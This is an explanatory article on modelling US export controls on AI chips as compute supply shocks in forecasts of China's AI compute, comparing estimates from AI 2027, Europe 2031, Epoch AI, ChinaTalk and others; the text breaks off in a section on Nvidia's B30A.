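# Export controls and chip restrictions as compute supply shocks in AI forecasts

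## AI chips, export controls and the measurement of compute

Export controls are laws that require sellers to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or technical knowledge abroad. Since October 2022 the United States has applied them to the chips that train and run artificial intelligence (AI). The controls also cover chipmaking machines, and later rules added some of the parts inside the chips. China is the main target, so anyone forecasting AI progress there has to estimate how much the rules affect the country's computing power.

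AI chips are processors that do the same simple arithmetic on many numbers at once. The most common are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw images. They suit AI because running a neural network mostly involves multiplying large tables of numbers. Developers need AI chips for training, which adjusts a model's internal values step by step to improve its output, and for inference, which is running the finished model for users. Compute is the processing capacity of chips suited to training and inference.

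Compute is a main input in AI forecasts partly because so much of AI developers' progress has come from using more of it. The research organisation Epoch AI estimates that the compute behind leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Better algorithms and more data also matter, but they are hard to measure. Chips are easier to track because they come from a few designers and company accounts contain evidence of their sales. Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei together supply the large majority of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a database of estimated deliveries. Governments can also stop chips at the border much more easily than they can stop ideas from spreading.

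A compute supply shock is a change in an actor's compute supply that a forecaster imposes from outside the model, here because of a trade restriction. For example, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, compares a version of 2026 in which Washington bans all exports of American AI chips to China with one in which it allows the sale of one Nvidia chip, the B30A. The trade rule is exogenous, meaning that the forecaster sets it. A quantity is endogenous if it responds to other things inside the model, as smuggling would if it rose with the price of banned chips. A shock can also increase supply, as when a government grants licences that it used to refuse.

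### What the United States controls

The controls cover finished AI chips, high-bandwidth memory and chipmaking equipment. *Where the Chips Fall*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), describes a deliberate sequence in which the United States blocked advanced chips, then the tools for designing and making them, then the components China might use to build such tools itself.

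A control on finished chips reduces China's imports but does not affect its own production. Many of these chips are made in Taiwan, so the US relies on the foreign direct product rule, which extends its licensing requirements to goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is stacked memory that sits beside the processor and feeds it data. The export control on HBM covers stacks exported separately. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) points out that it does not cover memory already in the same package as a processor. The control on chips may still cover the whole package. The memory control therefore affects Chinese chip designers such as Huawei, which is short of HBM for its own processors.

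Equipment controls reduce what Chinese factories can make. The best-known controlled item is the lithography machine, which uses light to print circuit patterns on silicon. The Dutch firm ASML makes nearly all the advanced ones. SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, has no machines that use extreme ultraviolet light (EUV), so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older machines, which takes longer and leaves more defects. Yield is the share of manufactured chips or packages that work. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) reports yields below 50 per cent at SMIC, against 90 per cent at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, for the same class of process. At those rates, SMIC must process nearly twice as much silicon to make the same number of good chips.

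### The rules from October 2022 to April 2025

Before 2022 the US government mostly restricted named companies, Huawei above all. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department office that administers export licences, shifted to controlling whole classes of technology with its rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The rule took effect in stages from 7 October 2022 and covered advanced chips and chipmaking equipment. Officials were to review most licence applications under a presumption of denial.

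The rule caught a chip only if it passed two thresholds at once. One concerned the speed at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, 600 gigabytes per second. The other concerned what later rules named total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-and-add steps, in trillions per second. The factor of 2 counts the two operations in each step, and b is the length of the numbers in bits. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 312 × 16, or 4,992, just over the threshold of 4,800. The H100 performs 989 trillion and has a TPP of about 15,800.

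Nvidia made versions of its chips for China, the A800 and H800, that kept the processing speed but had slower links. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress, reports that these versions exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second instead of 600. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. A forecaster who measured compute by processing performance alone would have found almost no shock from the 2022 chip thresholds.

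In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed that gap by using both TPP and performance density, which is TPP divided by chip area. By January 2025 the strictest category covered any chip with a TPP of at least 4,800, and any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Nvidia answered the 2023 rule with the H20, which has fewer working cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the B300, Nvidia's best chip in their data, has 3.54 times the TPP of the best chip exportable under the 2022 thresholds and 23.6 times that of the H20.

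On 2 December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the first controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024). It also announced controls on 24 types of chipmaking equipment and 140 additions to the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need special licences. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, which the next administration rescinded within months. On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The rules on a stronger chip, the H200, changed again in 2026.

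### How soon each control takes effect

A chip control cuts deliveries within weeks. Nvidia (2025) reported selling $4.6 billion of H20 chips in the quarter that ended on 27 April 2025, before the export licence requirement took effect. It could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and expected to lose about $8 billion of H20 sales in the next.

A chip control begins to affect new models after roughly one to two years, because a developer needs perhaps six to twelve months to procure and install chips and another six to eighteen months to develop and train a model on them. It affects inference sooner, because newly installed chips can start serving users immediately.

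Equipment controls work more slowly, because a factory keeps the machines it has and is held back when it tries to expand or move to a finer process. China lost access to EUV machines in 2019, and the limit on SMIC was apparent by about 2023. If new controls follow that pattern, equipment controls from 2025 would begin to reduce chip output in the late 2020s and affect AI models a year or two later, around 2030. Controls on HBM and chip-design software probably take effect sooner than equipment controls but later than controls on chips themselves. These are rough judgements, but they suggest that someone who expects the decisive AI systems before 2030 can nearly ignore new equipment controls from 2025, though not the older ones, which already affect Chinese yields.

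The date of a rule is also an unreliable guide to when supply falls. Rules take time to draft, and temporary licences sometimes let sales continue after a rule takes effect. The Congressional Research Service notes that Chinese firms may use these periods to stockpile chips and equipment. Imports can then rise just before the month in which a model shows them falling.

### Counting in H100-equivalents

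Chips differ too much in speed for a simple headcount. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which equals the rated processing performance of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI takes the peak number of 8-bit operations per second that a chip can perform, divides it by the figure for the H100, and multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 performs about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so:

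1,000,000 TPUv7 × 2.3 = 2,300,000 H100e

Huawei's Ascend 910C is rated at 752 trillion 16-bit operations per second, against 989 trillion for the H100, which makes it about 0.76 H100e.

Some forecasters count in B300-equivalents, which use Nvidia's newer B300 as the reference chip instead of the H100. One B300 is about 2.5 H100e on 16-bit ratings but about 3.5 on TPP, because TPP uses whichever number format gives the highest score and the B300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers. The choice of format makes little difference for most chips, but it changes the B300's H100e value by 40 per cent, so two forecasts that both count in B300-equivalents may use different conversions to H100e.

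### What the H100-equivalent omits

Rated processing performance is a fairly good guide to a chip's speed in training. A training run handles many pieces of text together, and the chip uses each number it fetches from memory in many multiplications, so arithmetic speed tends to be the limit. The rating is a less reliable guide for inference, because a language model writes its answer one small piece of text at a time, and for each piece the chip must read through the model's stored values again while doing little arithmetic with them. The limit is then often memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves from memory to processor.

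Nvidia's H100 and H200 each count as one H100e. IFP explains that they contain the same processor die, but that the H200 has more high-bandwidth memory (HBM), of a more advanced type. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*, a set of hardware specifications and benchmarks, the H100 has a memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second and the H200 has 4.8. If a model takes up 70 gigabytes and serves a single user, the H100 can read the whole model at most 48 times a second and the H200 about 69 times, which limits how many tokens each can generate per second. Operators can generate more tokens by serving many users with each read, but this requires more memory, and the H200 has more of it.

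The H20 is an extreme case because Nvidia cut its processing power to satisfy the rules but kept its high-bandwidth memory. Counting it in H100 equivalents therefore makes it look much weaker than it is for inference. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) proposes an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips as well as processing speed. The choice of measure can greatly affect estimates of growth. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that capacity for agentic inference, in which models carry out tasks over many steps, grew 4.6-fold while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

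Networking and software limit the performance that developers get from their chips. A large training run spreads over thousands of processors that must keep exchanging results, and slow links leave them idle. Nvidia's links move up to 900 gigabytes per second per chip. Blablová and Rahman report that Huawei's network reaches less than half of Nvidia's bandwidth. Nvidia's programming system, CUDA, is twelve years older than Huawei's CANN, which developers describe as poorly documented and prone to crashes. Several Chinese companies therefore reserve their Nvidia chips for training and use Huawei's for inference.

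Tests by DeepSeek put Huawei's Ascend 910C at about 60 per cent of the H100's performance, below the 0.76 H100e at which it enters the count. Blablová and Rahman apply the 60 per cent to the H100's rated speed and conclude that the 910C reaches some 80 per cent of its own rating. But they also cite benchmarks in which the H100 reaches only 70 to 75 per cent of its rating. If DeepSeek compared the two chips' actual speeds, the 910C reached at most 60 per cent of its rating.

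### Stock and flow

An actor's compute stock is all the usable chips it holds at a given date. Its compute flow is what it adds in a period. A trade restriction affects the flow, but developers work with the stock.

Take an imaginary country that starts with 1 million H100e. In the first year it would add 500,000, of which 400,000 are imports and 100,000 come from its own factories, and both amounts would then grow 2.5-fold a year. That is about the rate at which Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, finds that worldwide quarterly sales have grown since 2024. A foreign government now stops all the imports from the first day. The flow falls by 80 per cent at once and stays there. The stock behaves differently:

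| End of year | Stock without the control (H100e) | Stock with the control (H100e) | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 million | 1.10 million | 27% |
| 2 | 2.75 million | 1.35 million | 51% |
| 3 | 5.88 million | 1.98 million | 66% |

A forecaster who treats an 80 per cent cut in new chips as an 80 per cent cut in total compute would be wrong by a factor of three in the first year. The error shrinks as old chips become a small part of the total, and it shrinks faster if the supply of new chips would otherwise have grown faster.

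Epoch AI's estimates of chip stocks count chips on delivery, before they are installed, and do not subtract retired chips. Sales are growing so fast that retired chips barely affect the world total, which had passed 15 million H100e according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. They matter more in a country under restriction, where older chips make up a larger share of the stock. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that about 10 per cent of the compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in China and 72 per cent in the United States.

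### From a chip count to a forecast

Forecasters estimate a country's stock of compute by adding up what it gets through each supply channel: licensed imports, smuggling, domestic production and renting machines abroad. Proxy fabrication, in which a foreign chip plant makes restricted designs for front companies, is a mix of these channels. Blablová and Rahman think Huawei probably obtained processors from TSMC this way, through orders placed by the Chinese firm Sophgo.

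When a control closes one channel, others may grow. The offset share is the fraction of the cut that these other channels replace. If smugglers replaced 100,000 of the 400,000 H100e that the imaginary country lost in the first year, the offset share would be 25 per cent and the shortfall in the stock would be 20 per cent instead of 27.

Compute concentration is the share of a country's compute that one AI project can use. In China, dozens of developers divide the supply. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency. For example, a project with 100,000 H100e whose algorithms need a third of the compute they needed in the base year has 300,000 H100e of effective compute. The capability lag is the number of months since the leader reached the follower's current level. If the best Chinese model of March 2026 matched the best American model of June 2025,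 the lag was nine months.

Forecasters know few of these inputs precisely. Even for chip sales, most of Epoch AI's 90 per cent intervals span a factor of about two. Many models therefore use Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws each uncertain input at random from a range and calculates the result. The many results form a distribution of possible gaps.

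## Three ways to write a chip restriction into a compute forecast

To include export controls, a forecaster has to turn a legal rule into a quantity of chips. Some forecasters assign China a share of the world's compute and lower that share to account for the controls. Others estimate the supply from each channel and add up the estimates, so a control reduces the supply from one channel. A forecaster can also assume a higher price for Chinese buyers and calculate how much compute they can then afford.

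The size of the shock is the difference between the forecast with controls and a hypothetical world without them, and that world differs across the three methods. In a share forecast, China would have a larger share of the same world total. In a channel forecast, it would import more chips legally, have no reason to smuggle them, and probably make fewer of its own. In a price forecast, Chinese companies would get more compute for the same money. Some forecasters describe only the world with controls, so readers have to guess how large a shock they assume.

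### China's share of world compute in AI 2027

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a research group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems take over most AI research during 2027 and progress speeds up sharply. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) estimates how much compute the companies and countries in the scenario would have.

Dean starts with the whole world, where the stock of compute grows from 10 million H100e in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or about 2.25-fold a year. This rate is the product of two others. Chips become 1.35 times as efficient each year, and factories produce 1.65 times as much chip area:

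1.35 × 1.65 ≈ 2.23

The 1.65 figure comes from the two steps that Dean expects to limit production: advanced packaging, which joins a processor to its memory, and making high-bandwidth memory. Dean expects capacity for both to double each year, then divides that factor of 2 by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. In this forecast, silicon wafers do not limit production before 2028, because AI chips used at most 3 per cent of TSMC's most advanced production lines in 2023.

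| Year | New compute (H100e) | World stock at end of year (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 million | 4 million |
| 2024 | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| 2025 | 11 million | 18 million |
| 2026 | 25 million | 40 million |
| 2027 | 60 million | 100 million |

Five years of production plus the roughly 2 million H100e that existed before 2023 would total 105 million. Dean's forecast has a slightly smaller stock because it assumes that chips last about four years.

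Dean then divides the stock among its owners. Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, which Dean calls China's Big Four, own 9 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and 8 per cent at the end of 2027. Even so, their compute grows from about 770,000 H100e to 8 million, because the world total grows so much.

Dean accounts for the export controls through a judgement about this share. Dean expects them to make chips slightly harder for the Big Four to get, but also expects the US to keep enforcing the controls poorly and China to make large numbers of chips about three years behind Nvidia's. No equation links these expectations to the fall of one percentage point.

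That one point does not capture the full effect of the controls, because the 9 per cent at the start already reflects two years of them. Measuring the full effect would require an estimate of China's share in 2024 without the controls, which Dean does not provide.

### Why the same group gives 12, 13 and 15 per cent

China uses more compute than the Big Four own. To estimate China's total use in 2024, Dean starts with the Big Four's 9 per cent of the world's compute and adds half of the compute in a "rest of the world" category, because much of it is in Malaysia and Singapore, where Chinese companies probably rent it or smuggle it into China. That category also holds 9 per cent, so the total is 9 + 4.5, or about 14 per cent. Dean expects China's share to be about 13 per cent at the end of 2027.

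The rule that gives China 14 per cent for 2024 gives only 10.5 per cent for 2027, not 13. By then the Big Four own 8 per cent and the rest of the world owns 5, and the rule adds half of that 5 to the 8. To reach 13 per cent, China would have to use all the compute in the rest-of-the-world category or rent a lot from American companies. Dean mentions significant smuggling to other Chinese organisations but gives no figure for it.

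The 12 per cent is the compute China puts into developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work. Dean expects China to devote 90 per cent of its compute to AGI by the end of 2027, and 90 per cent of 13 per cent is about 12 per cent. Dean's summary also gives "around 12%" as China's share of all compute, which looks like the same number described more loosely.

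The 15 per cent comes from a later post in which the AI Futures Project answered critics of the scenario. The project estimates that in 2024 the United States had about 75 per cent of the advanced chips suitable for AI, China 15 per cent and everyone else 10 per cent. It expects these shares to stay about the same through 2027, even after allowing for smuggling and growth in Chinese manufacturing. The post does not explain why its figure is higher than Dean's.

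The two versions also differ in how much of this compute China can concentrate in one effort. The post has a single national project using 10 of China's 15 percentage points, while Dean has AGI work using 12 of 13. With 100 million H100e worldwide, the post therefore gives China 2 million more in total but 2 million less for its main AI effort. The group's forecast that China will trail by three to six months depends on the compute in that main effort, so the higher national share does not make it more favourable to China.

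### How Europe 2031 changes the regional shares

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* (2026), part of a scenario about Europe's position in AI, reuses much of the AI 2027 forecast and extends it to 2031. It measures compute by the electrical power of AI data centres, in gigawatts (GW).

The AI Futures Project had expected 435 GW of AI compute worldwide by 2030. Europe 2031 forecasts about 370 GW by 2031, up from about 30 GW at the start of 2026. Growth is slower in this forecast mainly because chipmakers will not have enough EUV lithography machines, and it falls from about 2.2-fold a year today to 1.25-fold by 2031. As a check, the forecast assumes about 700 of these machines by 2031. If half their capacity went to AI chips, they could produce 390 to 430 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031, slightly more than the forecast needs.

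The bigger change is in who has the compute. An earlier draft of Europe 2031 gives the AI Futures Project's updated shares, which leave almost nothing for countries other than the United States and China:

| Region | AI Futures Project, 2026 | AI Futures Project, end of decade | Europe 2031, for 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 87% | 84% | just under 70% |
| China | 11% | 16% | about 15% |
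| Europe | part of the 2% below | close to 0% | about 5% |
| Rest of the world | about 2% | close to 0% | about 11% |

Europe 2031 keeps China's share almost unchanged and moves compute from the United States to other regions. Its figure for Europe comes from a database of existing and announced AI data centres of at least 10 MW. These add up to about 2 GW by the end of 2026 and almost 21 GW by 2031, and Europe's share rises to 8 per cent in 2028 before falling back. The figure for the rest of the world is less well supported. Large announced projects in the United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia, India, South Korea, Canada and Brazil total almost 24 GW, or about 6 per cent of the 2031 total. The other 5 percentage points of that group's share must come from smaller or unannounced projects.

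In the scenario's epilogue, Europe tries much harder to build data centres and reaches a 15 per cent share. The US share then falls by about 9 points and China's by about 1.5, but the world total stays the same because chip factories are already working close to capacity. China loses little because it is already moving away from Western chips.

If factories are at capacity, an export control sends chips to other buyers instead of reducing the supply. Suppose the United States has 69 per cent of world compute and China has 15, a ratio of 4.6 to 1. If a control stops China from buying chips that make up 5 of those points and nobody makes them, the ratio rises to 6.9. If American companies buy those chips instead, it rises to 7.4. A forecaster who subtracts chips from China without adding them to another buyer's total will slightly underestimate the gap.

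### Adding up supply channels

The channel method builds China's stock from its parts:

stock next year = surviving stock + licensed imports + smuggling + domestic production + proxy fabrication

Surviving stock is what remains after old chips fail or their owners retire them. The other four terms make up the year's flow. A forecaster can represent a new control by lowering licensed imports and then decide separately whether smuggling and domestic production will rise in response.

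When front companies order processors from TSMC for Huawei, Huawei packages them in China and sells them as Ascend chips. A forecaster who counts every Ascend chip as domestic production and then adds a separate term for proxy fabrication will count those processors twice.

The equation leaves out rented compute because the machines already count in another region's stock. Adding them to China's total without subtracting them elsewhere would make the regional shares sum to more than 100 per cent. Access to rented machines is also easier to lose, since a government can order the owner to stop serving Chinese customers, while a chip already in China is very hard to recover. But rentals are too large to ignore, as King (2026), in *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, estimates that even a modest share of American cloud capacity could already be raising China's compute by more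 than 60 per cent.

Erich Grunewald, who studies AI chip smuggling, used the channel method to forecast how much compute China would acquire in 2026. His median is 320,000 B300-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval from 150,000 to 600,000. At 2.5 to 3.5 H100e per B300, the median is 800,000 to 1.1 million H100e.

The equation also needs a starting stock. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips. That is a little over 1 million H100e out of a world total of about 20 million. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100e smuggled in by then, which brings the stock to about 1.7 million. Few of these chips are old enough to retire in 2026, perhaps 60,000 H100e of Nvidia A100s from before the controls. Adding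 Grunewald's median for the year gives a stock of roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e at the end of 2026.

Licensed imports have been far below the upper end of Grunewald's forecast, which was 890,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips. That many would have been 250,000 to 360,000 B300-equivalents and could have matched the median for all channels combined. Grunewald (2026) reports in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* that by November only about 40,000 had entered mainland China since the US government allowed the sales in December 2025. That is at most 16,000 B300-equivalents, so China can only reach the median if the other channels supply nearly all of it.

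### Why the medians do not add up

The medians of the channels in a forecast like Grunewald's usually do not add up to the median of the total. This is a property of medians and does not imply a mistake in the forecast.

Take two independent channels, each equally likely to bring in 50,000, 100,000 or 300,000 H100e. The median of each is 100,000, and the two medians add up to 200,000. But there are nine equally likely combinations, with these totals in thousands:

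100, 150, 150, 200, **350**, 350, 400, 400, 600

The median total is the fifth, 350,000. Each channel has a small chance of being very large, and the chance that at least one is very large is greater than the chance for either alone. Compute channels are often skewed this way, because smuggling cannot fall below zero but could be several times the central estimate. Averages, unlike medians, can be added across channels. Each channel here averages 150,000, and the total averages 300,000.

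Adding the ends of several 90 per cent ranges does not generally give a 90 per cent range for the total either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates China's whole stock, including rented machines, at 2.8 million H100e, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The central figure is the sum of about 460,000 H100e from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling, 904,000 from domestic production and 1,026,000 from rentals. The low end of the range is likewise the sum of the four channels' low ends, and the high end is the sum of their high ends.

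Adding the ends of the ranges in this way is right only if all the channels are high or low together. If they are independent, legal imports, smuggling, domestic production and rentals are very unlikely to all be near the bottom of their ranges at once, so the true 90 per cent range is narrower. The median is probably also somewhat above 2.8 million, because the estimates for smuggling and rentals extend much further upwards than downwards. Nick Corvino separately estimated how much compute Chinese developers need to train and run their models, and also arrived at about 2.8 million. That is some reassurance, although ChinaTalk says it would be shocked if the number were accurate to better than an order of magnitude.

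The channels are related, but they don't always rise and fall together. If the US refuses licences, Chinese buyers have more reason to smuggle, so smuggling is high when legal imports are low. If Chinese companies want more AI chips for some other reason, legal imports and smuggling can both rise. A Monte Carlo simulation includes these links only if the forecaster adds them.

It is easy to link smuggling to licensed imports in the wrong way. Grunewald's forecast takes its smuggling input from CNAS (2025), a report by the think tank Center for a New American Security. The report estimated that smuggled chips made up between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute that China acquired in 2024, with a median of 10 per cent. If a forecaster held this percentage fixed while cutting licensed imports, modelled smuggling would fall too, but a stricter control would more likely increase smuggling.

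The world without controls is hard to describe in this method. Blablová and Rahman report that Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI compute market before the controls. Suppose that without controls China would have acquired 100 units of compute in a year, 90 from Nvidia and 10 from its own factories. With controls it gets 20 units under licence, 20 from smugglers and 30 from its own factories. Licensed imports have fallen by 70 units, but the total has fallen by only 30, because smuggling and extra domestic production have replaced 40. Treating the fall in licensed imports as the shock would more than double the shock's estimated size.

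### Raising the price of compute

The AI Futures Project also describes the controls as a price increase. It tentatively estimates that compute costs Chinese companies about 60 per cent more than it would without sanctions, because they cannot easily buy the most cost-effective chips. It adds that, according to public reports, Chinese companies were spending about a quarter as much as American companies on AI chips in 2025.

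The calculation is simple:

compute bought = spending ÷ price

At a price of 1, American companies that spend 100 get 100 units of compute, and Chinese companies that spend 25 get 25. If the controls raise the Chinese price to 1.6, Chinese companies get 15.6 units, or 37.5 per cent less, and the American advantage in new compute grows from 4-fold to 6.4-fold. This assumes that Chinese and American buyers would pay the same price without controls. The AI Futures Project concludes that the gap between the countries will stay about the same size. It puts the American share of existing chips at 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent, which is a 5-fold gap. A 6.4-fold advantage in new chips would slowly widen it.

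Spending accounts for most of the American advantage in this calculation, a factor of 4 against 1.6 for the controls. This seems at odds with the group's view that enforcing the controls is the most important thing the US could do in an AI race with China. The view is easier to reconcile with the calculation if the controls also reduce Chinese spending, which they may do by limiting the chips that companies can buy. In that case, the 60 per cent covers only part of the shock, because the difference in spending is partly an effect of the controls.

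The result depends heavily on how buyers respond to the price. The 37.5 per cent fall assumes that their budgets stay fixed. If Chinese companies, or the government behind them, were determined to have a certain amount of compute, they could spend 60 per cent more and get the same amount. If they were very sensitive to price, so that the amount they bought was inversely proportional to its square, they would get 1 ÷ 1.6², or 39 per cent, of what they would otherwise have bought. The 60 per cent estimate doesn't show which of these cases is closest.

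Modeling a restriction as a higher price works best when buyers can get around it by paying more, whether for smuggled chips or for less efficient Chinese ones. The AI Futures Project points out that Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system needs about twice the wafer area and memory area of Nvidia's to reach the same performance, which might double the cost of manufacturing it. A higher price is less suitable for modeling a quota, because once the permitted chips are sold, buyers cannot legally get more at any price.

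The price estimate gives a rough size for the shock missing from Dean's forecast. If China has 13 per cent of world compute after a 37.5 per cent cut, it would otherwise have had 13 ÷ 0.625, or about 21 per cent, and other countries would have had less. The controls would then have reduced China's share by about 8 percentage points, whereas the Big Four's share falls by only 1 point in the forecast. The true reduction is probably smaller, because some of the 13 per cent is foreign compute that Chinese companies rent, and the controls may not raise its price by as much.

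### The complaint about Chinese production

Some readers complained that AI 2027 ignored China's ability to make its own chips. Dean bases the production forecast on TSMC and the South Korean memory maker SK Hynix, and mentions Chinese factories only briefly when dividing up ownership. A week after the scenario came out, Huawei announced the CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 of its Ascend chips, and the complaint seemed more pressing.

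The AI Futures Project replied that China's share already includes domestic production, smuggling and legal purchases. It argued that Chinese factories could not catch up quickly enough to matter by 2027. Huawei's best chips still relied on wafers from TSMC, and SMIC's own process had lower yields and worse performance. The project thought China might make significant amounts of homegrown chips in the early 2030s if the US continued to enforce its controls poorly, and in the late 2030s if the US enforced them well and extended them to key equipment and components. It agreed that China would be in a strong position if the decisive advances in AI came in the 2030s.

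The reply is convincing about the total but does not fully answer the complaint. Dean gives no number for Chinese production, so a reader who thinks it will be twice as high cannot work out how much the 13 per cent should change. In a channel forecast, that reader could double the term for Chinese production.

Later evidence supports each side on a different point. Epoch AI found that during the year to April 2026 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI compute in China, measured by rated performance, so the critics were right that domestic production should be estimated separately. But Huawei took the lead partly because Nvidia's official exports had stopped, and China's share of the compute owned worldwide has fallen over time. Chinese factories have so far not made up for the lost imports or closed the gap with the United States.

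### China's share according to the 2026 estimates

AI 2027 has forecast the world total well so far. Dean expected 18 million H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's estimate is about 20 million. China's share is harder to check because estimates range from 5 to 21 per cent, mostly due to differences in what they count.

| Source | China's share | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, by ownership | just over 5% | Chips that Chinese companies owned at the end of 2025, without smuggled or rented ones |
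| The same, plus the median for smuggling | about 9% | Chips that Chinese companies owned, including smuggled ones |
| Epoch AI, by destination | about 10% | Chips that have ended up in China since 2022, including Chinese-made ones |
| Europe 2031, from Epoch AI's ownership data | 11.5% | Electrical power of the chips |
| Dean, for the end of 2027 | about 13% | All compute that China uses, including some in other countries |
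| ChinaTalk | about 14% | Legal, smuggled, Chinese-made and rented compute |
| AI Futures Project, for 2024 to 2027 | about 15% | Advanced chips that China has, including smuggled ones |

Smuggling explains most of the difference between 5 and 10 per cent. Adding Epoch AI's median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100e to the roughly one million that Chinese companies own through other channels raises their share of the world's 20 million to about 9 per cent. The world total stays the same because Epoch AI already counts the smuggled chips as sales to buyers elsewhere.

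The figure of about 10 per cent comes from customs records and domestic production data, so it is based on where chips went, not who owns them. A chip in a Malaysian data centre that serves a Chinese company counts as Malaysian. Customs records can show some chips smuggled through other countries. In 2024 and 2025, for example, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI.

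The 11.5 per cent figure uses the same ownership data as the 5 per cent figure but measures power instead of performance. Europe 2031 explains that Chinese hardware needs more electricity for the same work. Together, the two figures imply that an H100e in China uses about 2.5 times as much power as one elsewhere. Nvidia's H20 probably adds to this gap, because Nvidia cut its processing performance much more than its power use. Europe 2031 accepts the distortion because its readers have to plan electricity grids, and because Europe and the US use the same hardware. Its 15 per cent for China in 2031 is therefore not comparable with the 15 per cent in the AI Futures Project's post. If Chinese chips still needed 2.5 times as much power in 2031, 15 per cent of the world's AI power would provide only about 7 per cent of its processing performance.

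Including rented compute raises the estimate from about 9 to about 14 per cent. Without the million H100e of rentals, ChinaTalk's total would be 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's combined figure for owned and smuggled chips. Grunewald likewise thinks smuggled and remotely accessed chips probably make up almost half of China's compute.

Wu Hequan of the Chinese Academy of Engineering gave a much higher figure, telling a conference in September 2026 that China had 21 per cent of global computing capacity and the United States 46 per cent. Li Xuanmin (2026) reported the speech in *China’s share of global computing capacity likely to reach 30% by 2030* for the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. "Computing capacity" probably includes ordinary servers as well as AI chips, which would make the figure a poor guide to the effect of chip controls.

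Smuggling is the largest uncertainty in the shares that exclude rentals. Epoch AI's 90 per cent range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e, which would put China's share at the end of 2025 between about 7 and 13 per cent. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026), in *No Red Flags*, say that more than 1.5 GW of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At the 750 to 1,000 watts per H100e that Dean gives for 2024 and 2025, this would be 1.5 to 2 million H100e. Their figure includes chips from 2026 but still suggests that Epoch AI's median may be too low.

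Dean's figure of about 13 per cent for China's use therefore looks reasonable if one includes rentals. The ownership shares look too high. Dean gave the Big Four alone 9 per cent at the end of 2024, while Epoch AI gives all Chinese companies just over 5 per cent a year later, or about 9 per cent with smuggled chips. The AI Futures Project's 15 per cent is higher still. At the end of 2025, the difference between 15 and 9 per cent of the world's compute was about 1.2 million H100e, more than Grunewald's median for all the compute China would acquire in 2026.

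China's share of world compute also seems to be falling, although the AI Futures Project expected it to hold steady and Europe 2031 expects it to rise. If the world adds 25 million H100e in 2026, as Dean forecast, the total will reach about 45 million. A Chinese stock of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e would then be about 6 per cent of the total, down from 9 per cent a year earlier, even though that stock would have grown by about 50 to 60 per cent.

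## Legal access: licensed chip sales and rented foreign data centres

Chinese companies can get foreign compute legally by buying chips under a US licence or by renting machines that stay abroad. The estimate of 2.5 to 2.8 million H100e for the end of 2026 relies on a forecast of large licensed imports, but few of those chips arrived. Forecasters have modelled the purchases in detail but know much less about the rentals, although ChinaTalk puts them at more than twice China's legal imports.

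To forecast chip deliveries under a sales rule, a forecaster has to estimate how many chips the rule allows, how many of them Chinese companies would buy, and whether those chips would come from extra production or from other customers. IFP did this twice in late 2025, for two Nvidia chips that the US government was considering for export. IFP opposed both sales, but it published enough of its assumptions for readers to recalculate many of the results.

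### The B30A scenarios

The B30A was a chip that Nvidia planned to sell in China, with half the performance of the B300 at about half the price. A buyer could make up for the weaker chip by buying twice as many. IFP's *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) estimates that a large training cluster of B30As would cost about 20 per cent more than an equally powerful one of B300s, and expects subsidies to cover the difference.

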